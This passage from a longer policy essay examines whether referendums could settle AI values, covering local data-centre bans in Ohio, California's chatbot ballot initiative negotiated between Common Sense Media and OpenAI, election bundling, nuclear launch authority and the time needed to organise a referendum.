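Most of the new limits apply to future projects. WVXU expects data centres in Ohio that already have permits, or are under construction, to go ahead largely as planned, and state law often protects existing approvals. In Piqua, 67% voted for a ban, but the city said it did not know whether the ban would affect Meta's $1 billion data centre, which was already under way. In Urbana, a developer was already suing over earlier restrictions. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it fought the case and lost.

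Residents also removed some of the officials involved. Piqua's commissioners had used an emergency procedure to approve the Meta project without the usual three readings, and voters recalled three of them, each by at least 70%. Urbana's mayor lost a recall vote with 73% against him. The LessWrong commenters who thought leaders could do as they liked once in office overlooked recall votes, though many places don't have them and a small town is much easier to organise than a country.

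The votes are weak evidence of what people want AI systems to do. WVXU's reporter found that residents worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secrecy around the projects. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, where 77% voted for a ban, a campaigner against a project said she did not oppose AI in general.

No statewide measure in November 2026 seems to have concerned AI itself. BTPM's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) lists data centres and AI among the subjects of the 146 statewide measures, but under that heading it describes only local votes on data centres. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, concluded that those local measures were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Ballotpedia News counted two statewide initiatives on data centres, in Ohio and Massachusetts. The Ohio initiative, which its organisers postponed to 2027, would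 ban large data centres but would not regulate how AI systems behave.

### Sites, bans and laws

In most of these ballots, people voted on a site, a ban or a complete law. Austrians voted on one power plant and the people of Wilmington on four pieces of land. The Swiss and Italians voted on bans or on the laws that allowed new plants, and the Swiss also voted on an electronic identity scheme as a whole. Kazakhs approved the building of a nuclear plant but did not vote on who should build it or what type of reactor to use.

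Such questions suit a yes-or-no ballot, and anyone can see whether the authorities obeyed the result. There are close precedents for a vote on whether to build a large data centre or release a certain kind of AI system, but not for a vote on how a system should weigh honesty against the risk of harm.

A few votes have come closer to setting rules for automated decisions. In 2025 voters in the canton of Zurich voted on an initiative for a right to "digital integrity", including a right not to be judged by a machine. Labud and colleagues report that 25.4% supported it and 44.4% supported parliament's counter-proposal, so both failed. In 2020 Californians rejected, by 56% to 44%, a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments of each defendant, based partly on statistical tools. Klaus and colleagues mention neither that vote nor the privacy initiative on the same ballot. Their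 Californian examples are a 2020 vote on the employment status of app-based drivers and a 2022 vote on electric vehicles.

The privacy initiative is the most useful of these precedents for a vote on AI values. Californians approved it with 56% of the vote, and it created an agency and instructed it to write rules on how businesses use automated decision-making. Voters settled the general aim and left the details to specialists. The agency took almost five years to finish the rules.

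## Who gets a vote called, and who can stop it

A sceptic on LessWrong said that a referendum takes a coordinated rebellion. They were describing citizens' initiatives, so how well the remark applies to a vote on AI values depends on how often citizens start votes on similar questions.

In their European dataset, Silagadze and Gherghina found that 94% of referendums on adopting or overhauling a constitution were either mandatory or started by political authorities. Citizens started 47% of those on moral questions such as abortion and divorce. AI values are probably more like those moral questions than like a new constitution, so the sceptic's description fits about half of the closest cases. The citizen-started share would probably be higher if the dataset included Switzerland.

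### Three routes to a ballot

When the law requires a referendum, leaders can't bypass voters, although they usually still decide whether to propose the change. Egger and Magni-Berton (2026), in *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*, describe two Pacific island states, Niue and Nauru, whose parliaments wanted to extend their own terms from three years to four. Both had to hold referendums, and voters rejected the change. Nobody could use this route for AI values unless a country first passed a law requiring a vote, because a company's specification is not part of any constitution.

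Governments and parliaments have the easiest route to calling a referendum. *Dealers of Direct Democracy* (Singh, 2025) cites a count of 171 countries with some form of direct democracy, including 131 where elected representatives can start a vote. Representatives don't always need a majority to do this. In Lithuania, a quarter of the members of parliament can force a constitutional referendum, and in 2024, 60 of the 141 members did so over dual citizenship.

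Collecting signatures is harder. Swiss citizens need 100,000 to propose a constitutional amendment, or 50,000 within 100 days to challenge a new law. California has allowed initiatives since 1911, and Klaus and colleagues report that people have submitted 2,152 of them. Only 401 reached the ballot, and voters passed 35% of those, so about one proposal in fifteen became law. Sponsors there also need money to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures in six months, which a company or trade union can raise more easily than an informal group of protesters.

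### Why leaders call votes

Leaders often call referendums they could have avoided. Singh's thesis reviews the research on their motives and lists settling conflicts within a party, weakening the opposition and gaining legitimacy. In Britain, for example, Harold Wilson's Labour government was divided over staying in the European Community, and the 1975 referendum let ministers campaign on opposite sides. In Slovakia, politicians started votes in 1994, 1998 and 2010 to improve the standing of a prime minister or a party.

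A referendum can also shift responsibility for an awkward decision. Austria's government let voters decide on the Zwentendorf power plant after the opposition refused to share the blame for opening it. In 2015 the Greek government asked voters whether to accept its creditors' terms for a bailout.

Singh models the choice as a game with three stages. A leader decides whether to call a referendum on an issue, the referendum takes place, and a general election follows. The leader calls the referendum only if it improves the chance of re-election. In simplified form, let *b* be the chance of re-election without a referendum, *w* the chance after winning one and *l* the chance after losing one. If the leader would win the referendum with probability *q*, calling it pays when

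*qw* + (1 − *q*)*l* > *b*

If *b* is 50%, *w* is 58% and *l* is 45%, the leader benefits from calling the vote when the chance of winning is above about 38%. A leader may therefore call a vote even when defeat is more likely than victory.

Winning a referendum can make a leader more popular. In Singh's model, a referendum can also help a leader whose position on an issue is unpopular, because settling the issue before the general election stops it from counting against them. For example, a government that voters distrusted on AI might call a referendum on AI, then campaign for re-election on the economy. The model predicts that leaders use referendums to seek popularity when voters judge each issue on its merits, and to remove awkward issues when voters mostly follow their party. Singh leaves testing these predictions against past referendums to later work.

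Leaders also misjudge their chances. In April 2024 President Noboa of Ecuador put eleven proposals to voters, combining popular security measures with more contested changes, and won nine. Nineteen months later voters rejected all four of his next proposals, including one on foreign military bases.

### How governments cancel, sink or imitate a vote

Slovenia came close to voting on defence in 2025. That June, NATO leaders agreed to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP. Levica, the junior party in Slovenia's governing coalition, proposed a consultative referendum on whether to raise Slovenia's own spending to 3%, and parliament approved it by 46 votes to 42. Prime Minister Robert Golob responded by announcing a second consultative vote, on whether Slovenia should stay in NATO at all. He presented the choice as meeting the alliance's obligations or leaving. On 18 July, after heavy domestic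 and foreign pressure, parliament cancelled both votes by 44 to 7.

A few months later, Slovenian citizens forced a referendum on assisted dying. In a consultative vote in 2024, 55% had supported legalising it, and parliament passed a law in July 2025. Opponents needed 40,000 signatures to force a referendum on the law and collected 46,000. In the binding vote that November, 53.4% rejected the law. Parliament could cancel the defence votes because it had called them itself, but it could not cancel a vote that citizens had secured by petition.

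Governments can also try to make a vote fail. Italy's five referendums in June 2025 needed a turnout above 50% to count. The CGIL trade union confederation had gathered more than four million signatures for four questions on employment law, and a small party 637,000 for one on citizenship. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni opposed the proposals, and senior figures in her coalition urged people to stay at home. About 30% voted, so none of the results counted.

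Where a referendum needs a minimum turnout, a boycott can defeat a proposal that would win an ordinary vote. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and 35% of the electorate supports a proposal, 25% opposes it and the rest never vote. If both sides turn out, turnout is 60% and the proposal wins with 58% of the vote. If its opponents stay at home, turnout is 35% and it fails. In Italy turnout was so low that the votes might have failed even without a boycott. Egger and Magni-Berton write that eight of nine Italian referendums reached the threshold between 1974 and 1995, and only four of 34 since. They seem to count voting days in the earlier period and separate questions in the later one, which exaggerates the number of failures, but the share reaching the threshold has still fallen sharply.

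Hungary's government avoided the legal referendum procedure for its 2025 consultation on Ukraine and used an online tool instead. Center for Democracy Studies Aarau's *Manipulated Referendums* notes it is unclear whether anything stopped people from voting more than once. In Guinea, the military government held an official referendum on a new constitution but severely restricted opposition parties and the media, and it reported about 90% in favour. An AI vote organised either way could give a leader a mandate without showing what people wanted.

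Some governments repeat a vote or change the rules. Palau voted repeatedly on a compact with the United States that conflicted with a nuclear ban in Palau's constitution. The compact passed in 1993, after the country had lowered the threshold from 75% to a simple majority. John Matsusaka studied 70 years of attempts by US state legislatures to change the rules on direct democracy. According to Egger and Magni-Berton, he found that legislatures proposed an average of 2.2 restrictions in each two-year electoral cycle, and four restrictions for every proposal to expand voters' rights.

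### California's chatbot initiative

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have made companies meet safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors. These chatbots are AI systems that simulate human relationships. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, had sponsored the bill. Newsom instead signed a narrower law that dealt mainly with disclosure and warnings.

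Nine days after the governor announced the veto, Common Sense filed an initiative that kept much of the bill's content. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*, the draft went further than the bill. It would have sorted AI products for children into four levels of risk, required safety audits, let children who suffered harm sue, and banned smartphones in schools. This fits the sceptic's idea of a rebellion fairly well, since the sponsors were trying to bypass a governor who had just refused them.

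On 5 December OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed a rival initiative. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* describes its main requirements. Chatbots would have to tell users under 18 that they were talking to AI, and developers would need procedures to prevent chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm. Most of this was already in the law Newsom had signed.

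If both measures had passed, only the one with more yes votes would have taken effect. A strict measure with 55% in favour would have lost to a mild one with 60%. OpenAI could therefore have blocked stronger rules without persuading voters to reject them. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* reports that critics called the rival filing manipulative and thought OpenAI meant it to block stronger protections.

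On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) says that it wrote the text. The measure would have required companies to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings for those under 18
- provide parental controls, with alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm
- assess risks to children every year and undergo independent audits
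- stop targeting advertising at children
- stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children or making them emotionally dependent

The last of these is the kind of rule about how an AI system should behave that a developer puts in its specification. A vote on the measure would have come closer to a vote on AI values than any of the year's ballots on data centres.

The merged version left out the school smartphone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic conversation. According to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the merged version also dropped the families' right to sue. According to the same report, OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million to the campaign, a figure attributed to two unnamed people with knowledge of the arrangement.

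Other campaigners objected to the terms and to how the two sides had agreed on them. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two groups that had sponsored earlier technology laws warned legislators that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could leave out emotional distress. One of their leaders, John Bennett, complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates and legislators who had been working on the issue together. He also found the tactics puzzling. Campaigners usually begin with a stronger demand than they expect to get and use it to bargain with the legislature, but Common Sense had compromised before that bargaining began.

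Whatever OpenAI's share in the drafting, the merger gave the company influence over a question about how its own product should behave. OpenAI had the money to run a rival campaign, which gave Common Sense a reason to settle, and it did not need to win an election or persuade a majority of legislators. Companies had already used California's initiative process in 2020, when Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on the successful measure that exempted them from giving their drivers full employment benefits.

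### Signatures, and what happened next

Accounts of the measure differ on how many signatures it needed. CalMatters (2026) described it as an amendment to the state constitution, which would have required 874,641 signatures. Ballotpedia described it as an ordinary law, which required 546,651, or 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. The California Secretary of State published an official title calling what appears to be this measure an "initiative statute", so the lower figure is probably correct.

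The difference also affects how easily legislators could have changed the rules later. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the narrower 2025 law, welcomed the merger but thought a constitutional amendment would be too hard to update. As a statute, the measure would have been somewhat easier to change. California normally requires another popular vote to change a law passed by initiative, but this one allowed changes in keeping with its purpose if two-thirds of the legislature and the governor agreed. Even so, it would have been hard to update the rules as quickly as AI changes.

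The merged measure does not seem to have reached the November ballot. The California Secretary of State lists Common Sense's original draft among those that failed to qualify. By late March, Common Sense was supporting a new bill in the legislature. Several more ambitious AI initiatives also failed to reach the ballot, including one for a state commission that could license AI companies and approve or refuse increases in their systems' capabilities.

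On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed more than ten bills on children's safety online. One of them, SB 1119, requires companion chatbot companies to carry out annual risk assessments and independent audits, as the merged initiative would have done. It also requires them to notify parents in some cases when a child threatens self-harm. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). Another of the laws bans toys with built-in chatbots for four years (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*).

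The threat of a vote may have helped to bring about the chatbot law. The legislature had already passed a strict bill in 2025, but Newsom vetoed it, so he was the one who needed persuading. Within a year of the veto, he signed a law with some of the initiative's main provisions. But he was under other pressure too. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, had sued OpenAI, and Meta had agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion to settle a case about harm to children. The overlap between the initiative and the law does not show which of these pressures persuaded him to sign.

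California's rules make such bargaining easier. A 2014 law lets sponsors withdraw an initiative after it has qualified, up to 131 days before the election, so they can trade it for legislation (Ballotpedia, *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification*). On 25 June 2026, that year's deadline, the California Secretary of State (2026) announced the withdrawal of two measures, one to make rideshare companies more liable for sexual misconduct and one to limit lawyers' fees in car accident cases. The timing suggests a deal but does not prove one.

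### Does winning an election settle the matter?

Even if voters have good judgment, there is a case for leaving AI policy to elected leaders. Voters can remove a leader who handles it badly, but after a bad referendum decision there is no one to remove. Leaders also have expert advisers, and on nuclear weapons they see information that governments keep from the public. Legislators can amend a bill and hold hearings where other people point out its faults, as Padilla argued about the chatbot rules. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a broad bill on the most advanced AI models, which a referendum could only have accepted or rejected. A group of experts then produced a report, legislators wrote a new bill based on it, and he signed that bill a year later.

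This is a good argument for giving leaders a role, but it doesn't show that the winner of an election has public consent for a particular AI policy. The LessWrong commenter had that further claim in mind when imagining a leader telling unhappy citizens that they should have voted for someone else. Because an election bundles issues together, its winner may even hold the less popular position on AI.

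Suppose five people choose between two candidates, Reed and Shaw, who disagree about tax, health care and AI. Each voter supports the candidate they agree with on most of the three issues.

| Voter | Agrees on tax with | Agrees on health care with | Agrees on AI with | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reed | Shaw | Shaw | Shaw |
| 2 | Shaw | Reed | Shaw | Shaw |
| 3 | Shaw | Shaw | Reed | Shaw |
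| 4 | Reed | Reed | Reed | Reed |
| 5 | Reed | Reed | Reed | Reed |

Shaw wins by three votes to two, yet three of the five voters prefer Reed's policy on AI, and majorities also prefer Reed's policies on tax and health care. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. It may be rare in real elections, but the example shows that a candidate can win even when most voters oppose each of the candidate's policies.

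Shaw could reply that the voters agreed to let the winner decide, whether or not they liked each decision. That is a reasonable defence of Shaw's right to govern, but it does not show that voters chose Shaw's AI policy. A developer's chief executive cannot make the same argument, because the public did not elect them.

Separate votes reduce bundling but do not end it. Californians would have had to accept or reject the merged chatbot measure as a whole, including its rules on advertising and audits. Initiatives also do not free politics from the influence of the wealthy. Egger and Magni-Berton summarise a study by Markus Wagner, who compared answers to 399 survey questions in Switzerland with the policies that followed between 1972 and 2017. He found that initiatives put the concerns of people with middling incomes and education on the agenda, but only the preferences of the affluent and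 highly educated independently affected which proposals became law.

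## Nuclear launch: the order and the policy

Americans' only direct say in a nuclear launch is their choice of president. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the president's order. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* traces the president's sole authority to order a launch to President Truman, who introduced it at the end of the Second World War to limit the power of his generals. Today's critics of sole authority worry instead about the power it gives the president.

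### Ten minutes to decide

If American warning systems detected an attack, events would run roughly as follows:

1. The president joins an emergency call with the defence secretary and senior military commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options.
2. The president picks a response from a book of war plans, which a military aide carries in a satchel called the "football". If there is time, the president can ask for a new plan.
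3. The president gives the Pentagon personal codes that prove the order is genuine.
4. The order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which prepares the weapons for launch.

Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting the attack, briefing the president and passing on the order all take some of this time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

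A national vote could not be held in ten minutes. Even if every citizen had a secure voting app, the government would have to wake people up, explain a warning that might be false, and reveal its options to the attacker as well as the voters. Congress could not meet in time either. The members of Congress and analysts who want to limit the president's power accept this, and most of their proposals would not restrict retaliation.

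Several other people help to carry out a launch. For example, firing land-based missiles takes four officers in two control centres, according to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019). Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

### When there is more time

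The ten-minute limit applies only to retaliating before incoming missiles land. A country considering first use has more time. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that the president would have two or three days to decide on a first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. A president who feared an imminent attack might have less time.

Two or three days is enough time to consult the cabinet or congressional leaders, and perhaps for Congress to vote, but not for a referendum. A public campaign would also warn the opponent, who might strike first. Voters therefore cannot decide on a launch order in either case.

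Even for retaliation, the time limit depends partly on policy. American submarines would probably survive an attack, so the president could wait for the missiles to land before responding. Waiting would guard against false alarms, which the United States received several times during the Cold War. India plans for delayed retaliation, which van Buuren says could in principle let more people take part in the decision. But the attack may kill the people with authority to respond before they can use it.

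Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation immediately but set a later time for carrying it out. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because it could weaken deterrence and worry allies.

### What voters could decide in advance

Governments settle most of the rules for a launch in peacetime, and voters could in principle decide them.

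| Rule | Current US policy | Possible ballot question |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Allowed, with the circumstances left deliberately unclear | Should the law ban using nuclear weapons first? |
| Sole authority | The president alone may order any launch | Should one person keep this power? |
| A second official's consent | Not needed | Should the defence secretary or attorney general have to agree? |
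| Consent by Congress | Not needed | Should first use require a vote in Congress? |
| Alert level | Forces are ready to launch within minutes | Should the country give up launching before an attack lands? |
| Succession | Unelected cabinet secretaries can inherit the president's authority | Should only elected officials be able to order a launch? |

These questions are better suited to a yes-or-no ballot than a specification for an AI system is. They also change slowly. The United States has kept its forces ready for a prompt launch since the Cold War. In the campaign before the 1963 vote, the Swiss government objected that weapons technology changes too quickly for referendums. That objection applies less to rules about who may give an order.

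The legal obstacles are harder. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and according to FAS's *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*, it is unresolved whether even Congress may limit the president's power to launch. Robert Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, notes that the framers of the Constitution dropped an earlier clause that let Congress direct military operations, which suggests they wanted the president to do so. Other scholars think Congress has complete power over the military. A constitutional amendment, the route Ludlow proposed for referendums on war, would avoid the dispute but would need much broader support.

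### Who decides in other countries

Lewis and Tertrais compared the nine nuclear-armed states. Much of the information is secret, so some entries are uncertain.

| Country | Who can authorise use | Does a group deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No |
| Russia | President, possibly with the defence minister and chief of the general staff | No |
| Britain | Prime minister | No |
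| France | President | No |
| China | Central Military Commission, which the president chairs | Apparently |
| Israel | Prime minister | Apparently not |
| India | A political council that the prime minister chairs | Apparently |
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and military chiefs | Apparently |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | No |

Pakistan comes closest to voting on a launch order. Its committee has ten members, about half of them from the military. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) reports that the members must reach consensus, but Lewis and Tertrais cite a retired general who said a majority would be enough. Lewis and Tertrais think the military would decide in practice, though it would probably want civilians to share responsibility.

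Sources also disagree about whether anyone can check the British prime minister's power to order a launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that defence officials could appeal to the monarch against a wrongful order and that Parliament could force the prime minister out through a vote of no confidence. Lewis and Tertrais quote experts who insist that the decision belongs to the prime minister alone. A parliamentary vote could remove a dangerous leader before a crisis, but would probably come too late to stop a launch.

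Other nuclear powers have found ways to share the decision, but none includes voters. Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that opponents take a threat less seriously when a group must approve the launch. They suggest that some form of deliberation might suit every nuclear state, since most are very unlikely to face a surprise attack that destroys all their weapons. Their work supports adding a second official or a small council, but it does not show that deterrence would survive a public vote.

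### Proposals to limit the president

American reformers have been trying to restrict the first use of nuclear weapons for more than fifty years. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment by Senator William Fulbright that would have required congressional approval or a declaration of war for it. In 2017 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that attracted 81 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, but neither chamber voted on it.

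In January 2025, Markey and six other senators introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The House version was still in committee in May 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the Senate's 2025 defence bill. The Nuclear First Strike Security Act, a separate proposal from the Office of Rep. Scott Peters (2025), would require additional certification before a first strike, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*

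The Congressional Research Service lists two other proposals before Congress. One would commit the United States to no first use, and the other would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress has not declared war. Dumbacher thinks laws to restrict first strikes are unlikely to pass, because few members of Congress have supported them.

The debate became more urgent during the 2026 war with Iran. On 7 April, President Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In response, the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) called for the president to consult congressional leaders before first use, except in cases such as stopping an imminent nuclear attack. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) also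 appealed to officials and legislators. By November, more than 200 organisations were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear strike on Iran, according to *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

All of these proposals would move power between officials without giving voters a direct say. Nobody with the power to hold a referendum on launch policy has taken up the idea, so it fails the first practical requirement.

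Singh prefers to require consent from two cabinet members. The defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal, so military officers would not have to judge the law themselves. However, the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so they would be a weaker check than Congress on a president determined to launch.

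### Experts, citizens and consent

Some people oppose a public vote because they think nuclear policy needs experts. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this view "guardianship", or rule by a few people who supposedly know best. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". He blamed secrecy for much of this, but thought that even without it the public would find nuclear policy hard to understand and control. He also suggested that elite control might be a temporary response to a new situation.

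Experts can judge better than voters whether a submarine fleet would survive an attack, but they cannot determine from that knowledge how many foreign civilians a country may kill to save its own soldiers. The president's sole authority to order a launch is also a poor example of rule by experts, since the president needs no knowledge of nuclear strategy and may ignore everyone who has it.

Elaine Scarry, whose work van Buuren discusses, focuses on consent. A conventional war needs many people to fight and make equipment, and they can withdraw their support by refusing to enlist or disrupting production. A nuclear war needs very few people and could be over before anyone else could object. Scarry calls this a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that the US Constitution cannot justify it.

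A referendum on launch policy would restore some public consent, but less than Scarry's comparison requires. Voters could approve a rule years before a war without knowing who would be president or which country would be the target. Van Buuren makes a similar point about defence budgets, arguing that approving an arsenal does not mean agreeing to any particular use of it.

In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren separates the limits on democracy that governments have chosen from those inherent in the weapons. Governments could share authority more widely and keep fewer secrets. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, too long for voters to hold the responsible leaders to account. But a nuclear war may leave no functioning state to hold an election, and people in other countries would suffer without having had a vote. Van Buuren calculates that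 even if every American and Russian had a say, they would make up only about 6% of humanity. The paper concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, though governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic.

Secrecy would affect some ballot questions more than others. Voters might need classified information to judge whether the country could safely wait out an attack, but they need much less of it to decide whether one person should be able to start a nuclear war.

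### What a vote would do to deterrence

Defenders of nuclear deterrence want retaliation to be fast and certain, so that an attacker cannot hope to escape it by destroying the government first. They also want some ambiguity about first use, so that an opponent cannot tell how far it can safely go.

In Singh's example from the 1991 Gulf War, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. American leaders had privately ruled out a nuclear response, and analysts disagree about whether the threat worked. If American voters had already banned first use, Iraq would have had good reason to treat the warning as a bluff.

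Van Buuren shows why such bluffs are hard to reconcile with public debate. Suppose 30% of voters would use nuclear weapons first in some wars, 40% want to threaten first use but never carry it out, and 30% want to give up the threat. A referendum asks whether to ban first use. If the 40% vote against the ban to preserve the threat, the ban loses by 70% to 30%, although 70% of voters oppose ever striking first. If they vote for the ban, they lose the threat. They cannot explain their real preference to fellow citizens without also revealing it to the opponent.

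The United States has promised to protect several countries that have no nuclear weapons. These allies rely on its policy on first use but would have no vote in an American referendum on it. Many of them want the United States to keep the option of first use, and Singh warns that some could build their own weapons if it gave that option up.

These are serious objections to a ban on first use, but their strength is uncertain. China and India have both declared policies of no first use while relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Some theorists think that possessing the weapons is enough to deter an attack, because no opponent can be sure that a country will keep its promises. Singh doubts that such declarations mean much. A ban approved in a referendum might be more believable than a leader's promise, because a later leader would find it harder to drop, and in that case it would reassure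 opponents more but deter them less.

Requiring a second official's consent would give up less ambiguity. An opponent would learn who had to approve a launch, but not when they would approve one. Singh's main objections to involving Congress are that the House and Senate might disagree, and that an opponent could attack while they argued. Those problems would arise if Congress had to debate a launch during a crisis. A peacetime referendum on who must approve a launch would avoid them, unless the rule it adopted required consent from Congress.

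### Would voters choose restraint?

The public may be no more cautious than its leaders about using nuclear weapons, though supporters of a public vote may expect otherwise. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, published in 2017, reports a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. As Singh describes it, they adapted the American government's choice in 1945 to an imaginary war with Iran. Respondents could support a nuclear strike that would cause mass civilian deaths or a conventional war that would kill many American troops. A majority were willing to support a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians.

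Singh concludes that a president might not lose public support even after an illegal first strike. The experiment also gives campaigners reason to doubt that voters would ban first use. So does Switzerland's 1962 referendum, in which voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons by almost two to one.

The experiment is a limited guide to how people would vote in a referendum on launch policy. Respondents chose between two terrible outcomes in the middle of a hypothetical war, with American lives at stake. Voters in peacetime would set a rule without knowing what kind of war it might apply to, and a campaign could expose them to arguments that the survey left out. The respondents' answers also had no consequences, so some people might choose differently if the strike were real.

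Americans are more cautious about who gives the order. Dumbacher cites polling in which 61% said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Someone could support the strike on Iran in the experiment and still want a second person to approve it. A proposal to share authority would probably start with an advantage, though people who are uncomfortable with sole authority may not support a particular reform. A ban on first use would be harder to pass, because its opponents could describe a war in which keeping the ban would lead to American deaths.

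## How long a referendum takes, and whether AI development leaves the time

A country could hold a referendum on launch policy in any quiet year, because launch rules have changed little since the Cold War. AI developers release new models every few months, and some revise their specifications almost as often. A vote on AI values therefore has to finish before the systems change so much that the question no longer applies.

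### The stages of a vote

Some of the most careful estimates of how quickly a referendum can be held come from Britain, where researchers asked in 2018 and 2019 whether there was time for a second vote on leaving the European Union. In *The Mechanics of a Further Referendum on Brexit Revisited*, Renwick, Russell and colleagues (2019) put the minimum at about 22 weeks from parliament's decision in principle to polling day. Renwick, Russell and James divide this into 11 weeks to pass the law and test the question, a one-week buffer and ten weeks of regulated campaigning. Sargeant, Renwick and Russell explain what happens at each stage.

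| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Parliament passes a law setting the question, the electorate and the date | 11 weeks |
| Question testing | The Electoral Commission, which oversees British votes, tries out the wording on members of the public and consults campaigners | Usually 12 weeks, perhaps 8 in a hurry; runs alongside the law |
| Buffer | Officials finish preparing for the campaign | 1 week |
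| Registration | Groups apply to lead the campaign on each side | 4 weeks |
| Selection | The Commission chooses the lead groups | 2 weeks |
| Final campaign | The lead groups make their case, with public grants and higher spending limits | 4 weeks |
| Voting and count | People vote, and officials count the ballots | A day and a night |

Other estimates are close to this one. Sargeant and colleagues estimated 24 weeks, but only because their calendar included two weeks of parliament's Christmas break. The UK Parliament's *Response to the vote on the Withdrawal Agreement and Political Declaration* cites the Institute for Government think tank's figure of 21 weeks.

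Real British referendums have taken longer. The 2011 vote on the electoral system came nine months after the government introduced the bill for it, and the 2016 vote on European Union membership came 13 months after its bill. Neither vote was urgent, and both bills had to wait through parliament's long summer break.

Parliament can move much faster. In 2005 it passed a fiercely disputed anti-terrorism law within three weeks. If it passed a referendum law that quickly, the vote could follow a ten-week campaign and take place in about 13 weeks, with hardly any testing of the question. The head of the Electoral Commission, Bob Posner, told MPs that a vote ten weeks after the law passed was possible in theory, but good practice was to allow six months (The New European's *How long does it take to organise a second referendum*). The House of Commons Library's *A second Brexit referendum* repeats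 the researchers' warning that the public might not accept the result if the law seemed rushed.

Even 22 weeks is probably too short for a first vote on AI values. Britons had been arguing about Brexit for years, and one of the two options was a deal that already existed on paper. Renwick and colleagues thought it would be hard to finish testing the question without a finished deal. If a new government spent three months renegotiating first, they expected the whole process to take closer to eight months. They also thought a three-option question would slow it down and a legally binding result would take slightly longer to prepare. No government has an AI specification ready to put to voters, so somebody would have to draft one first, which makes eight months a more realistic minimum than five.

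### Votes in days and votes in years

Greece held its 2015 referendum on its creditors' bailout terms only eight days after parliament approved the vote. The constitutional lawyers Contiades and Fotiadou (2015) called the referendum unconstitutional and undemocratic, and the dates in Constitutional Change's *The Greek Referendum* help explain why. Parliament approved the vote on 27 June, and the next day the government changed several existing referendum rules. The question asked about two technical documents. Their first official translation, published on 29 June, contained a mistake, and the corrected version appeared on 30 June, five days before the vote. The bailout programme also expired on 30 June, so voters were answering a question about how to complete a programme that had already ended.

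The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, objected at the time. Its guidelines recommended giving voters at least two weeks to decide, and the short notice left it unable to send observers (Reuters' *Greek referendum falls short of standards*, 2015). Its secretary general, Thorbjørn Jagland, also thought the question was unclear (The Irish Times' *Council of Europe head says Greece vote falls below standards*). About 62% of the electorate still voted, and 61% of those voters rejected the terms. The turnout shows that a government can get millions of people to the polls in eight days, but it is much harder to give them a clear question or a fair chance to think about it in that time.

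Crimea's 2014 referendum on joining Russia was also arranged very quickly, in ten days, according to Prospect's *What would happen in the case of a second EU referendum*. Russian forces controlled the peninsula at the time. The Council of Europe's *Holding referendums during wars and military threats is against European standards* notes that the Venice Commission, the Council's constitutional advisory body, concluded that a democratic referendum was impossible in those circumstances. An emergency serious enough to justify a rushed vote may also prevent a fair one.

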